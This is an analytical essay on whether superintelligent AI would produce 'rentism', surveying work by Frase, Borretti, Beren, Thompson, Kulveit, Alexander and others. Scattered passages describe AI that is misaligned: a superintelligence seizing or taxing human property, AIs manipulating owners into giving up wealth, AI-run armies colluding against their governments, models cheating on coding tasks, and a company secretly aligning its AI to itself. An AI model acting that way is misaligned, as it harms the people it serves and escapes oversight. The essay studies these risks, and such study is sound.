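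In a more detailed version of the model, rent can create a class of owners. The owners of AI collect their rent, about an eighth of a country's output, as licence fees. If they live in the country, inequality at home is higher, with a Gini coefficient of 0.60 instead of 0.54, and an ordinary wealth tax can reduce it. If they live abroad, they use the fees to buy the country's companies and eventually own about 70 percent of its capital.

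A 15 percent tax on robots barely helped in the second case, because it missed the licence fees. A 10 percent levy on AI revenue cut the foreign share to about half. A 30 percent tax on fees leaving the country, with the revenue paid out to residents, cut it to 40 percent. The figures are probably too high, because foreign owners in the model can spend their fees only on the country's assets, when in reality they could also buy its exports. But they suggest that a country without its own AI companies would have to tax the rent before it left the country, because it could not tax the fortunes the rent created.

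## Would owners keep their property once machines do all the work?

Expropriation is the taking of property from its owners by a state, a majority, a rival or AI systems. It can take everything, unlike a wealth tax, which takes part of a fortune and leaves the owner secure in the rest. A rentier class lasts only if nobody expropriates its property for generations, so that a share someone buys in 2026 still brings in an income in 2126. People respect one another's property today for several reasons, some of which depend on people working.

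Jan Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, complains that most economists assume property is secure without asking what secures it. He points out that a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company. The right means something because the state has a monopoly on violence, can find out who breaks the rules and is willing to act against them. One of the works he criticises, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, forecasts ever-growing fortunes, which requires property rights to hold for a very long time. He calculates that if an analysis makes ten crucial assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 percent. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, though some are probably linked. Even so, a forecast of permanent fortunes fails if only the assumption about property is wrong.

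Frase's rentiers need enforcement more than most owners do. Unlike a farmer's land, a pattern for tea can't be fenced, so its owner loses his income as soon as courts and police stop pursuing people who copy it.

### Votes and revolts

People without property could lawfully take it by voting. If a few people owned the machines and nobody else earned a wage, most voters would gain from seizing them. Voters hold back today because many of them own property and because confiscation discourages the work and investment that create more wealth. Automation would weaken the second reason, because machines would produce just as much whoever owned them. Most Americans already support a transfer as large as the one Sanders proposed.

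Economists who model AGI mostly leave such votes out. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, admits in an interview with Patel that neither his models nor Trammell's include politics. He expects the speed of job losses to matter a lot. A rapid rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would be a national emergency, and governments showed during the COVID pandemic that they can spend fast in one.

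A slow decline in people's jobs might provoke much less resistance than a sudden one. American telephone companies took from 1920 to 1940 to replace their operators, even though the technology already existed, and the operators found other work at lower pay. If AI pushed people into worse jobs at that pace, the majority might never unite against owners.

In the same interview, Trammell says he would like governments to raise money through a broad tax, buy shares with it and hand them out. He worries that voters will instead support a populist proposal to expropriate "some particular company that everyone happens to know about". Owners with diversified holdings would lose least from such a proposal, while the founder of a famous AI company could lose nearly all his wealth.

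The threat of revolt has protected people who had no vote. Carvalho adopts economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power to democratic states because they feared riots and strikes. Unrest put the elites in physical danger and stopped their factories. Robots would keep the factories running through any strike, and Carvalho thinks elites might then try to undo public schooling, pensions and unemployment insurance.

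He also describes how rich families could escape taxation by leaving the market. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars, spends the profit on food, clothes and staff, and pays tax at almost every step. It could convert the factory to make robots, which would grow its food and clean its house. The family would then buy and sell nothing, so the government would have no transactions to tax. A feudal lord couldn't withdraw like this, because he needed a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and many others to run his estate.

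A family living this way would no longer be rentiers, since it would collect no fees. It would still need land, energy and minerals, and someone would have to keep other people off them. Carvalho's scenario is therefore closer to Frase's exterminism than to rentism, even if resources are plentiful.

Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, and the historical theory behind it does not quite fit the present. Nineteenth-century elites had to decide whether to grant the vote, whereas owners in today's democracies would have to take it away or make it useless while voters could see this happening and still had time to respond. His remedies are meant for the period when voters can still respond. He wants competition authorities to limit the control companies accumulate, even where consumers pay low prices, and he suggests choosing some legislators by lot, who would at least have no campaigns for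 donors to finance.

### Does automated policing end the threat?

The best evidence that AI can suppress unrest comes from China. Carvalho cites two studies by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, who found that local governments respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these systems help suppress it. China also exports the technology to many other countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. But the findings concern protests in a state with a large human police force, where most people have work and something to lose, so we can't infer from them how well cameras would contain a majority with no income.

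Robots would matter more than cameras. Frase expected rentism to need a great deal of guard labour, but human guards have friends and relatives among the people they guard against, and some refuse to shoot. Robot soldiers could remove this limit on repression, which is one of the oldest. Owners would not necessarily be safer, because the robots would protect whoever commands them, and that might not be the owners.

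The essay *Against the permanent underclass* uses the Roman senators to show how owners can lose power to the people who enforce their position. The senators' slave plantations could produce more cheaply than free farmers, many of whom fell into debt or sold their land and leased it back. Later emperors made occupations hereditary, and under Constantine the law tied many landless farmers to the land they worked. This gave the senators something like a permanent underclass, but they relied on soldiers from outside their class to enforce the arrangement, and power gradually passed to the soldiers. By the eighth century, senators were no longer the ruling class in almost any part of the former western empire. Some of their descendants survived by joining the new military and church elites, especially in Gaul.

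The same essay gives an earlier example, the proscriptions of the dictator Sulla. He seized the estates of rich senators who had backed his opponents and had those he caught executed. Their wealth made them targets because it made them a possible threat. The essay compares this to Putin's Russia, where oligarchs live in luxury but can be killed if they oppose the security services.

The comparison with Rome is loose, as the essay acknowledges. The senators' decline took centuries, and most investors would be satisfied with property rights that lasted half as long. Roman soldiers also wanted land and power for themselves, whereas robots might have no desires of their own. The danger would then come from the people who commanded the robots, such as a general, a president or the head of the company that made them.

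### Owners nobody needs

Fernando Borretti thinks the state is a greater danger to owners than the crowd. His essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026) is a reply to people who hope to get rich before AI takes their jobs. He imagines a pyramid with AIs and robots at the base, doing all the work, a very thin layer of shareholders above them, and the state at the top. The state enforces property rights and can therefore change them.

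Ruling classes have had useful roles. Aristocrats supplied army officers, and today's rich run companies and decide where to invest. Machines could do all of this too. The AIs doing the labor could then operate without shareholders, and the state would not need shareholders either, because it could give the AIs orders directly.

Borretti expects the owners to lose their property in a war. In this scenario, the state wants to requisition aircraft and factories, and the owners go to court. But they have no army, and their wealth consists of claims that depend on the state's recognition. If the state's survival is at stake, it arrests them and transfers their shares. Generals and members of Congress replace the board of an arms company, and the AI that runs it continues building missiles.

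One objection is that countries that respect property tend to be richer than countries that confiscate it. Borretti replies that this is because people create the wealth, and they work and invest less if they expect to lose the results. He argues that an obedient AI would keep working as before, and compares AIs to bees, which return to work after the beekeeper has taken the honey.

As Borretti says, the argument depends on whether rich people control the state. He thinks they have much less political power than most people believe. Carvalho expects AI companies to gain a great deal of political power, because when income from wage taxes collapses, a government will have to negotiate with the companies that still have money and give them a say in its spending. Companies might also merge with the security services, and they could punish opponents by cutting off their access to AI.

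Both could be right about different owners. The founders of a company that works closely with the army might become part of the state and keep everything. Someone with a thousand shares in the same company would keep her claim only as long as the founders and the government found it convenient to pay her.

The AI would also have to work for a new owner, just as the bees in Borretti's analogy would have to accept a new keeper. A company could design its AI to stop working without the founders' consent, which would give the founders some leverage. But the state could still arrest them, and a company already has a strong motive to comply with lesser demands. Anthropic complied when the US government made it withdraw two models in June 2026. The government interrupted the company's business without taking its property, so the episode is evidence that the state has power over owners, but not that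 it wants to replace them.

Imas thinks shares would protect people better than a government cheque, which depends on who is in power. Borretti's argument applies to shares too, since the same state decides whether to honour them. A government that seized one founder's stake would anger one powerful person and might please millions of voters. But if every citizen held an equal stake, seizing it would turn everyone against the government, which matters as long as they can still vote or revolt.

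Borretti does not think that the officials who expropriate the rich would stay in charge either. People need sleep and take time to understand a report, so a state that let AIs make its military decisions would have an advantage over one that waited for its generals. Each state in a conflict would hand over more decisions, until the remaining officials only chose from lists of options that AIs had written. Trammell expects something similar in peacetime. He thinks the custom of reserving legislation and the courts for humans is transitional, because more efficient political systems run by AI would probably outcompete the rest.

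Democracies have often beaten autocracies, but Borretti argues that this record doesn't favour states that keep people involved, because humans governed both sides. A democracy of apes, he writes, would not defeat an autocracy of humans. The argument is persuasive if AI surpasses humans by as much as humans surpass apes and if states keep fighting. But governments that fear losing control to their own weapons would share an interest in limiting them, although each would be tempted to cheat.

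### What happened to the landed aristocracy?

Human owners might lose their position without war or confiscation. In 2024, Beren compared humans living off AI with the landed aristocracies of Europe before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government when industry began to need enormous investment, so they seemed certain to own the new economy too. But within 100 to 200 years they had become minor figures, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

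Beren gives several reasons. The most valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories, canals and railways. An aristocrat could in theory have bought a little of everything, but the fastest growth came from new firms he had probably never heard of, and many of their founders needed only a small loan to start. Even when he did invest, the managers knew far more about the business than he did and made most of the decisions.

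Landlords also lost their ability to take almost everything their tenants produced. They knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent just below that, but they had no idea what a factory would earn. Suppose a landlord lets a site for 1,000 pounds a year, a little more than a farmer would pay, and an industrialist makes 10,000 pounds there after his other costs. The industrialist keeps 9,000 pounds, which he can use to build a second factory. Beren expects AI systems to accumulate capital in the same way, because people will not understand the new industries well enough to charge AIs the full value of what they use.

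Small losses of this kind add up. Suppose the economy doubles repeatedly and human owners keep a fraction k of the gains on their capital, while AIs keep the rest and all the gains on their own capital. Each doubling multiplies human wealth by 1 + k and the human share of all wealth by (1 + k)/2. The table shows the results after ten doublings, when the economy is 1,024 times its original size.

| Gains that owners keep | Growth in human wealth | Human share of all wealth |
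|---|---|---|
| 99% | 974-fold | 95% |
| 90% | 613-fold | 60% |
| 50% | 58-fold | 6% |

Beren thinks established owners have probably kept less than half of the gains, both in the Industrial Revolution and today. In the last row, people are 58 times richer but own about a seventeenth of the economy. This fits his prediction that people would live much better than now while losing control of the future. He expects their political power to last longer than their economic power, and thinks governments might keep sharing a large surplus for some time.

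One reader of the essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this average counts only the families that survived. The French royal family, the Qing dynasty and the Ottoman caliphs did less well, and there were once far more nobles than people tend to imagine. Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million in the eighteenth century, about 2 percent of its population. England and Scotland together had only 322 peers in 1707, but many landowners who were not peers also lived on rents.

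Neither side gave figures on what happened to a typical landowning family, so the history doesn't settle whether a rich person today can expect to have rich descendants. It is more useful for judging whether a class can keep its power. Families can stay rich long after they stop ruling. A duke, for example, may still be wealthy, especially if a city grew over his family's fields, but he no longer decides who may work or what they must pay to live.

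Rentism could survive a change of rulers, since Frase's scenario does not require the same families to collect the fees forever. Beren compares AIs to the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats. That change replaced one group of people with another, but if AIs overtook human owners, no human class would be left to collect the fees.

The comparison fails if AIs want nothing for themselves. Another reader asked what would have happened if every industrialist and worker had been wholly devoted to making some aristocrat richer. The aristocrats would have kept their share, because these servants would have found the new industries for them and handed over the profits. AIs that reliably served their owners would do the same, so k in the table would be 1.

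Beren accepts much of this. He recommends keeping AIs under strict human instructions and preventing the development of any that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves. He also thinks companies have little direct reason to build independent agents. That is doubtful, because an agent that can pursue a long-term goal without supervision is worth more to an employer than one that can't. His argument therefore shows that human owners' share depends on controlling the AIs as well as owning them, but it doesn't show that the owners must lose.

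### When would a superintelligence limit what it takes?

AIs that human owners failed to control might steal wealth rather than wait for it to pass to them gradually. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) uses simple games to work out when a superintelligence would refrain from stealing. The AI in these games places no value on human welfare and aims to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that people own.

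In the first game, people can still punish theft, for example by fining the AI or cutting off its electricity. The AI buys the zinc if it expects people to punish theft, and they will punish it only if that costs them less than the theft. If the AI steals zinc worth 10 million dollars and punishing it would cost 50 million, people won't punish it. Thompson compares this to the crime that every society tolerates because perfect enforcement would cost too much. An AI that understood this might take small amounts from many owners.

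The AI in the second game is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their production to one that takes less. A patient AI therefore takes only some of the zinc, to avoid driving producers away. In the third game, people can't move production to a rival. Thompson argues that even a single all-powerful AI would behave like a rational autocrat and tax people instead of robbing them, because people who lose everything stop producing. He borrows the idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on dictators.

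The AI prefers taxation if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where S is what it gets in the year it steals everything, s is what it can steal in each later year, and T is what it collects each year if it only taxes. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit that arrives next year, so a patient AI has a high δ.

Suppose people produce zinc worth 100 a year. The AI can take all 100 once and then 10 a year from the discouraged survivors, or it can tax away 40 every year. Let δ be the value the AI places on income a year from now, as a fraction of the same income today. It prefers the tax if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At a δ of 0.9, the tax is worth 400 in today's terms and theft is worth 190. At 0.5, the tax is worth 80 and theft 110. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

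In Thompson's last game, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that hasn't been produced yet, so it has to pay in advance if it wants more. If a completed trade is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 30, it will pay as long as it values next period's zinc at least three-fifths as much as today's. Thompson took this game from Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

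Thompson concludes that people fare worst only if they cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But his games also require that people make something the AI wants. He defends this condition with comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by trading with someone who is worse than you at everything. The AI might make zinc better than people do, but it would rather spend its time designing nanomachines.

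Kulveit explains why this may not help. A human expert who does one job cannot do another at the same time, but an AI can start a copy of itself, so having an AI make zinc costs only what it takes to run the copy. People could still find work in principle, but their wage might be one ten-thousandth of today's minimum, or a tenth of a cent an hour where the minimum is 10 dollars. At that wage, the trouble of dealing with slow human workers could easily outweigh anything they produced.

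Rentiers are in a worse position than workers. By Hardt's test, a rentier stays outside production, so he has no work to withhold. Suppose the AI wants a power station that produces 100 a year and runs without its owner. If the AI seizes the station, it gets 100 every year, because the seizure doesn't reduce output. Taxing the owner would still bring in only 40 a year. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, seizure is worth 1,000 and taxation 400. Thompson's formula no longer applies, because he assumes that theft reduces later income. A more patient AI now has a stronger temptation to seize the station.

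Thompson's other protections also fail landlords. Landlords can't move their land to a rival AI, and they can't threaten not to produce it because it already exists. An inventor could demand payment before revealing a design, but labour-replacing AI would leave few human inventors. So although Thompson's model is good news for people who work, it gives an acquisitive superintelligence little reason to spare those who only own property.

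Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but might harm them by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, if they could agree on terms and enforce them cheaply. But it is hard to see what they would pay with, because anything valuable enough to interest the AI would also be worth stealing.

### Would AIs want property law for themselves?

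AIs might respect human property because they would need property rights among themselves. If millions of them traded, each would want assurance that the others would keep their contracts and leave its computers alone. A legal system that already enforced these rules would be useful to them, and seizing human property might make every AI doubt that its own was safe.

One reason to let AIs own property is that an AI with savings would have something to lose if the law broke down, and so more reason to obey it. Guive Assadi makes the case for such rights in an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI laboratories. The same rights would let AIs build up the independent capital that Beren fears.

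The legal paper *AI rights for human safety* faces the same difficulty. When a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, one of its authors replied that much depends on whether people keep an advantage, absolute or comparative, in producing some goods. Thompson relies on the same condition. Customers who insist on a human nurse or musician might give people that advantage, but only if AIs, or people with money, still want such services.

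AIs could also keep property law for themselves and exclude people from it. Slave-owning and colonial societies protected their own members' property while denying property to others, and those members did not usually think their own estates were in danger. Taking human property would worry AIs only if they thought the same could happen to them. They would have more reason to worry if some AIs were weaker than others, or if humans and AIs owned so many companies together that nobody could seize one group's assets without damaging the other's.

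Owners might lose their property even if nobody broke the law. Governments already tax land, and a tax based on its most profitable use could become very high if AIs wanted the space. A person living in a flat with room for several hundred computer racks would owe what the racks could earn, and might be unable to pay. Shareholders in the companies that own the racks could keep up for a while, because their dividends would rise too. But if AIs could vote or draft the laws, they could raise the tax until the revenue was worth more to them than the presence of human owners.

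Persuading owners to give up their property might be simpler still. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AIs to five-year-olds dealing with adults. Parents can change what a small child wants, often just by explaining the consequences, and an AI might similarly persuade an owner to sell cheaply, invest badly or give everything away. The law protects children by restricting how adults may influence them. Owners might need similar protection to keep their property, perhaps including limits on their own right to sell.

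## Would superintelligence lead to rentism or to something else?

Secure property is only one of at least six conditions that would have to hold for superintelligence to lead to rentism. The table lists them, with what would probably follow if each one failed.

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| AI replaces nearly all labour | People still earn wages, and owners still need workers |
| People keep control of AI | AIs decide what happens to people and their property |
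| Property law continues | Whoever commands the AI takes what they want |
| Ownership stays concentrated | Most people live partly on income from their own shares |
| Rents survive competition | Prices fall towards cost |
| Owners do not share control | The public can lower the fees or abolish them |

Suppose each of the six conditions has an 80 percent chance of holding, whether or not the others hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, so someone could think every condition likely and still expect a different outcome. The combined chance rises to 53 percent if each condition has a 90 percent chance and falls to 12 percent if each has a 70 percent chance.

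Nobody can measure these chances, and they are surely not equal. The price cuts and losses at AI developers are a reason to give the fifth condition less than an 80 percent chance, and the threat of expropriation is a reason to doubt the third. A society could also fail to meet one condition and still resemble rentism. If only the fifth failed, a few people would own nearly everything, but anyone with a modest income could buy most of what they wanted.

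### Do the conditions hold or fail together?

Multiplying the six chances is not valid because the conditions are not independent, so learning about one can change the chances of the others. For example, more capable AI is more likely to replace labour but also harder to control. If people were certain to keep control of any AI too weak to take their jobs, an overall 80 percent chance of keeping control would mean a 75 percent chance in the cases where AI does replace labour. The total would then fall slightly, to about 25 percent.

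Other conditions reinforce one another. If a few people own nearly everything, they face fewer competitors and have more money to spend on politics, so the fifth and sixth conditions are more likely to hold too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar loop, in which companies that profit from replacing people use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes them richer still. But Kulveit and his colleagues don't expect the loop to leave owners in charge. Like Drago and Laine, they think institutions serve people only while they depend on people, and they warn that all of humanity, including the owners, could lose its influence. The process that concentrates ownership could therefore cause the second condition to fail.

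An example shows how much these links matter. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance of an orderly transition, in which each condition has a 95 percent chance of holding. Suppose there is otherwise an upheaval, in which each has only a 35 percent chance. Each condition still has an 80 percent chance overall, because 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.8. But the chance that all six hold is about 55 percent, more than twice as high as before.

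| How the conditions are related | Chance that all six hold |
|---|---|
| Independent | 26% |
| Orderly transition or upheaval | 55% |
| All six hold or all six fail | 80% |
| At least one always fails | 0% |

People could agree that each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding and still put the chance of rentism anywhere from 0 to 80 percent. People who think rentism is the default believe, in effect, that the inertia of existing law and ownership would keep most of the conditions in place at once.

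### The case for rentism as the default

Rentism could arise without anyone setting out to create it. Companies already have shares, patents and contracts, and courts enforce them. If people keep following the same rules while machines take over the work, owners' assets become more valuable and other people's labour becomes less so. Most other outcomes require somebody to change the rules.

An online essay also titled *Four Futures* puts this view most plainly. It argues that AI is improving so fast, and becoming so cheap to run, that scarcity is no longer a serious possibility. This rules out socialism and exterminism, leaving only Frase's communism, which the essay calls "prosperity", and rentism, "the default if nobody does anything". To show that gains do not spread by themselves, it notes that American productivity has risen by roughly 80 percent since the 1970s and median wages by roughly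 10 percent.

The essay's argument does not establish that cheap AI would make everything cheap, since cheaper computing does not supply more land or lithium. The wage figures show that most workers missed much of the gain, but some of it could have gone to highly paid workers rather than owners. The essay also assumes that people would keep control of AI and that property law would continue, the two conditions that superintelligence most threatens.

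A more detailed case for continuity came out of an argument about owning space. *On owning galaxies* takes the other side, attacking people who expect to trade OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies one day. It argues that today's fortunes would be worthless whatever a superintelligence wanted. It says an AI with its own goals would ignore entries in human databases, and one that truly cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve "the arbitrary distribution of wealth" that existed when it appeared.

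In the discussion below the essay, Scott Alexander replied that AI might simply follow its specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave, and so be neither hostile nor benevolent in this sense. Today's specifications resemble instructions to a good remote worker, who should serve customers well, obey national law and defer to some sort of corporate board. Alexander doubts that developers will have much time to change this approach before AI advances from remote worker to superintelligence. Policymakers would then ask obedient superintelligences for advice, and the new economy would grow out of the old one, with money still worth something. The people in charge would be rich and want to keep the present order. Anyone who wanted to replace it would lack the time and face all the usual difficulties of a revolution.

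Alexander defends this only as one of many possible scenarios. He agrees that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. When a reader objected that today's models still cheat on programming tasks, he answered that he was not calling them fully aligned. He was claiming that if people survive superintelligence, it may be because developers kept trying to align AI in this way and eventually succeeded.

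Other readers thought that the head of an AI company would rewrite the specification in his own favour. Alexander thought this would be very hard. In his example, Sam Altman would have to replace OpenAI's alignment team with people who were loyal and extremely competent, then spend months changing every important model without anyone alerting the government. He would also need such a large lead that no other company or country could respond. Alexander compared the plan to a hospital director trying to get his staff to poison the patients he disliked.

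One reader then asked whether a whole company might do what its chief executive could not. Its staff could align AI with the company's interests and lie about the published specification. Nobody would have to betray their colleagues, so Alexander's argument is weaker against this kind of plot. The result might be a form of rentism in which everyone pays rent to the company.

Another reader thought that superintelligence would disregard property in more than 90 percent of cases, but described how something like property could return in the rest. The people who controlled the AI might disagree about what to do with the universe and divide it, with each person ruling one part under a few shared rules, such as a ban on simulated torture. These people would own galaxies, but today's shareholders would get some only if the group chose to include them.

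Alexander based his scenario on one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In that ending, a committee of technology executives and government officials, five to ten of each, controls the superintelligence. The stock market soars, billionaires become trillionaires, and penthouses in Manhattan are further out of reach than ever. Wealth survives, as Alexander says, but even the richest tycoon has less power than the few people who control the AIs. Everyone also has enough to live on, so the story lacks the needless shortages that make rentism a dystopia.

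Owners are safest when change is too fast for legislatures to design a new system but slow enough that officials and AI companies still obey the old one. If change took several decades, voters would have many elections in which to tax fortunes or shorten patents. If it took a few weeks, whoever controlled the leading AI could act before courts or shareholders noticed.

Existing law also limits owners. If nobody changed it, patents would still expire, and in the United States a design made entirely by a machine would often have no owner. Unchanged law would therefore protect land, factories and company shares much better than the licence fees in Frase's story. Voters would also keep the power to tax, so a government could legally impose heavy taxes on wealth, which Zvi Mowshowitz calls the "nice" way of not respecting private property. Leaving the law unchanged could easily produce a society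 of very rich owners, but Frase's rentism would probably also require someone to strengthen patents and copyrights.

### Borretti's map

Fernando Borretti, who expects the state to take owners' property, thinks a permanent underclass is more likely without superintelligence than with it. In *Possible Futures* (2026), he arranges the outcomes as a tree of questions. He asks whether people will build superintelligence and, if so, whether it will have its own goals, follow a system of values or obey an operator. If it obeys an operator, the outcome depends on how many superintelligences there are.

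| What happens | Borretti's name for the outcome | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence, and people keep their jobs | Enduring Complementarity | AI helps workers without replacing them |
| No superintelligence, but AI does almost all jobs | Permanent Underclass | All income comes from capital or welfare |
| Superintelligence has its own goals, with fatal results | Classic Doom | It destroys humanity in pursuit of something else |
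| Superintelligence has its own goals, and people survive | Orion's Arm | It mostly leaves people alone and settles elsewhere |
| Superintelligence follows a system of values | The Singleton | One AI rules everyone |
| One superintelligence obeys its operator | The World State | The operator rules the world |
| A few superintelligences obey their operators | Power Concentration | A few operators hold power |
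| Many superintelligences obey their operators | MAD World | Many powers confront one another |

Before any of these outcomes, someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe, or a legitimate laboratory might accidentally start a pandemic because AI helped it do more dangerous experiments. Governments might also agree to stop the development of superintelligence first. Borretti calls this a Butlerian Jihad, after the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*.

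Borretti's Permanent Underclass is close to Frase's rentism, since goods may be abundant but most of the gains go to people who collect rents. He thinks a reform in the spirit of Henry George, the nineteenth-century economist who wanted to tax the value of land, could prevent this. In Enduring Complementarity, AI remains worse than people at some things. Workers move into jobs managing or dealing with other people and lose some bargaining power, but most are fine.

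Borretti thinks that once superintelligence exists, ownership matters much less than the AI's goals and whom it obeys. The Singleton would first stop anyone from building a rival, perhaps by watching everyone and destroying the chips that AI runs on. What happened next would depend on its values, which could be disastrous even if its makers meant well. Borretti imagines an AI that counts the happiness of all species equally, calculates that 80 kilograms of insects are happier than an 80-kilogram human, and replaces us with insects. In the World State, the outcome would instead depend on the operator's character.

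Borretti's map is persuasive about who would have the final say, but it separates ownership from superintelligence too sharply. An operator could tell a superintelligence to enforce existing property law, roughly as in Alexander's scenario, and the map gives that future no branch of its own. Under a World State, a ruler who liked the present order might leave every shareholder in place, and rentism would then last as long as the ruler wanted.

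A singleton could protect rentiers even more reliably. One of Borretti's examples is a "night watchman" that only prevents the creation of dangerous AI. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) takes the term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose night-watchman state enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens, but provides no safety net. Such a state would struggle in space, where news that an aggressor had conquered one galaxy might take millions of years to reach its neighbours. The subtitle therefore proposes "superintelligent surveillance". If such a night watchman also enforced patents, it would protect rentiers, and nobody could bribe, outvote or overthrow it.

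### One power, a few or many?

If superintelligence obeys people, it matters whether the people in charge are owners or officials. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, because the company's own government would probably see the danger and could stop it.

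These figures combine guesses with a simple model, and nonplus gives wide ranges. If they are roughly right, politicians are the people most likely to win absolute power. They could sell access to AI, but they would rule by command and would not need the income. The remaining 77 percent covers every future with more than 25 people in control, including a healthy democracy, so it is not the chance of rentism.

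Extreme inequality might also be a step towards this kind of rule. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists ways AI could go badly wrong, including a few people taking control of a democracy. One route begins with a split between a "permanent underclass and overclass", where the overclass holds most of the resources and then most of the political power. In that case, rentism would come first and end once the richest people could simply give orders.

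Competition between AI companies makes it harder for one of them to take control. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. But she thinks the leader could still gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. She also doubts that having many rivals would be enough to keep people safe. Every army would come to depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI. If the systems that ran the American and Chinese armies both had goals of their own, they might cooperate against both governments.

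Altman has described three endgames to OpenAI's staff, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). In the first, an international agency would inspect AI developers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. In the second, the leading developers would merge their research into a consortium that would supply models to participating countries. In the third, one company's AI would improve itself until the company could "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips its rivals need). Altman reportedly prefers the first and called the third terrible, but told staff that OpenAI could not risk falling behind.

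Rentism fits the first endgame best, because inspectors would leave private companies and their property in place. The consortium would face no competition and could charge very high fees, but governments would have a say in where the money went. In the third endgame, the winner would have little need to charge fees because it could take whatever it wanted.

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) prefers a "messy, plural world" in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. He argues that plural societies have historically been the most resilient and have done the most for people's freedom. Such a world would also make it harder to live on licence fees for AI, though it would do less to reduce rents on land and energy.

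### Frase's other three futures

Frase thought that communism could grow out of reforms. Richard Coughlin, a political scientist at Florida Gulf Coast University, describes the steps in his 2018 review of *Four Futures*. A basic income lets people refuse unpleasant jobs, so employers have to offer higher wages, which gives them a reason to automate the work. The new machines eventually become cheap enough to share, and people who can make what they need no longer depend on the basic income. With labour-replacing AI, the early steps would be unnecessary because machines would already be doing the unpleasant jobs. Communism would then depend on whether people could get machines of their own, which Frase's rentiers try to prevent.

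Frase would keep markets under socialism, the future in which equals share scarce resources. If everyone had a similar income, prices would show what people wanted most and discourage overuse of scarce goods. Prices do this badly today because rich people can outbid poor people who need something more. A superintelligence might be able to plan consumption without prices, but people would still have to tell it what they preferred.

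In exterminism, people could share the fate of horses, a comparison that Frase took from the economist Wassily Leontief and that Green repeats in a review of the book. The number of horses in the United States fell from 21.5 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, because engines had made most of them useless to their owners. Green was also struck by Frase's idea that the survivors of a mass killing, left alone with their robots, might dismantle the drones and live as equals, so that exterminism would end in communism. Frase, an American of European descent, adds that he is himself "the beneficiary of a genocide".

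### What reviewers found missing

Several reviewers wanted to know how a society would get from one future to another. Szetela complained that Frase says little about the struggles that would bring about an equal society. The reviewer in P2P Foundation's *Book of the Day* was more satisfied, and found Frase's thoughts on the path to communism the most interesting part of that chapter, which gives more attention to gradual change, like the passage from feudalism to capitalism, than to insurrection. These judgements can both be right, because Frase describes reforms that might lead to communism but doesn't explain how their supporters would defeat the owners who stood to lose from them. This omission matters more once machines do all the work, because strikes no longer put pressure on owners.

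Coughlin quotes Frase's view that, among his four possible futures, "there are paths that lead from each one to all of the others". If so, even if we correctly predicted rentism, we would not know where society would end up.

Pasquale objects in Commonweal that abundance can never be complete, because status goods and other people's time would stay scarce. Frase hopes that a hundred different status hierarchies would console people who fail in the main ones. Pasquale asks who would decide each person's place in them, and whether anyone would accept an equality so strict that it assigned places at random. He says that economics without scarcity, like dance without gravity, would soon have little in common with the form we know, and that what Frase describes might instead be "pure politics".

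Scarcity can be political, so the two questions behind Frase's grid are not fully separate. Suppose 100 people have 100 units of energy, and each needs one unit for a decent life. If they share equally, everyone has enough. If ten owners use 60 units for private space programmes, the other 90 people have 40 units, less than half of what they need. The energy supply is the same in both cases, but the second society looks like the scarcity column of the grid. Superintelligence could make this more likely by giving owners far more ambitious uses for energy. An economy that can easily supply everyone with everyday goods may still be too small for owners who want galaxies, which would give them a reason to treat everyone else as rivals for resources.

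*Peter Frase, Four Futures* (Carlyle, 2017) also questioned Frase's starting point, accepting the ecological crisis but calling the idea that technology would soon make most labour superfluous "genuinely debatable". AI has since made that idea much more plausible, though Borretti still includes a scenario in which most people have jobs. The PopMatters review of *Four Futures* objected instead that the typology gets lost among the book's many other debates.

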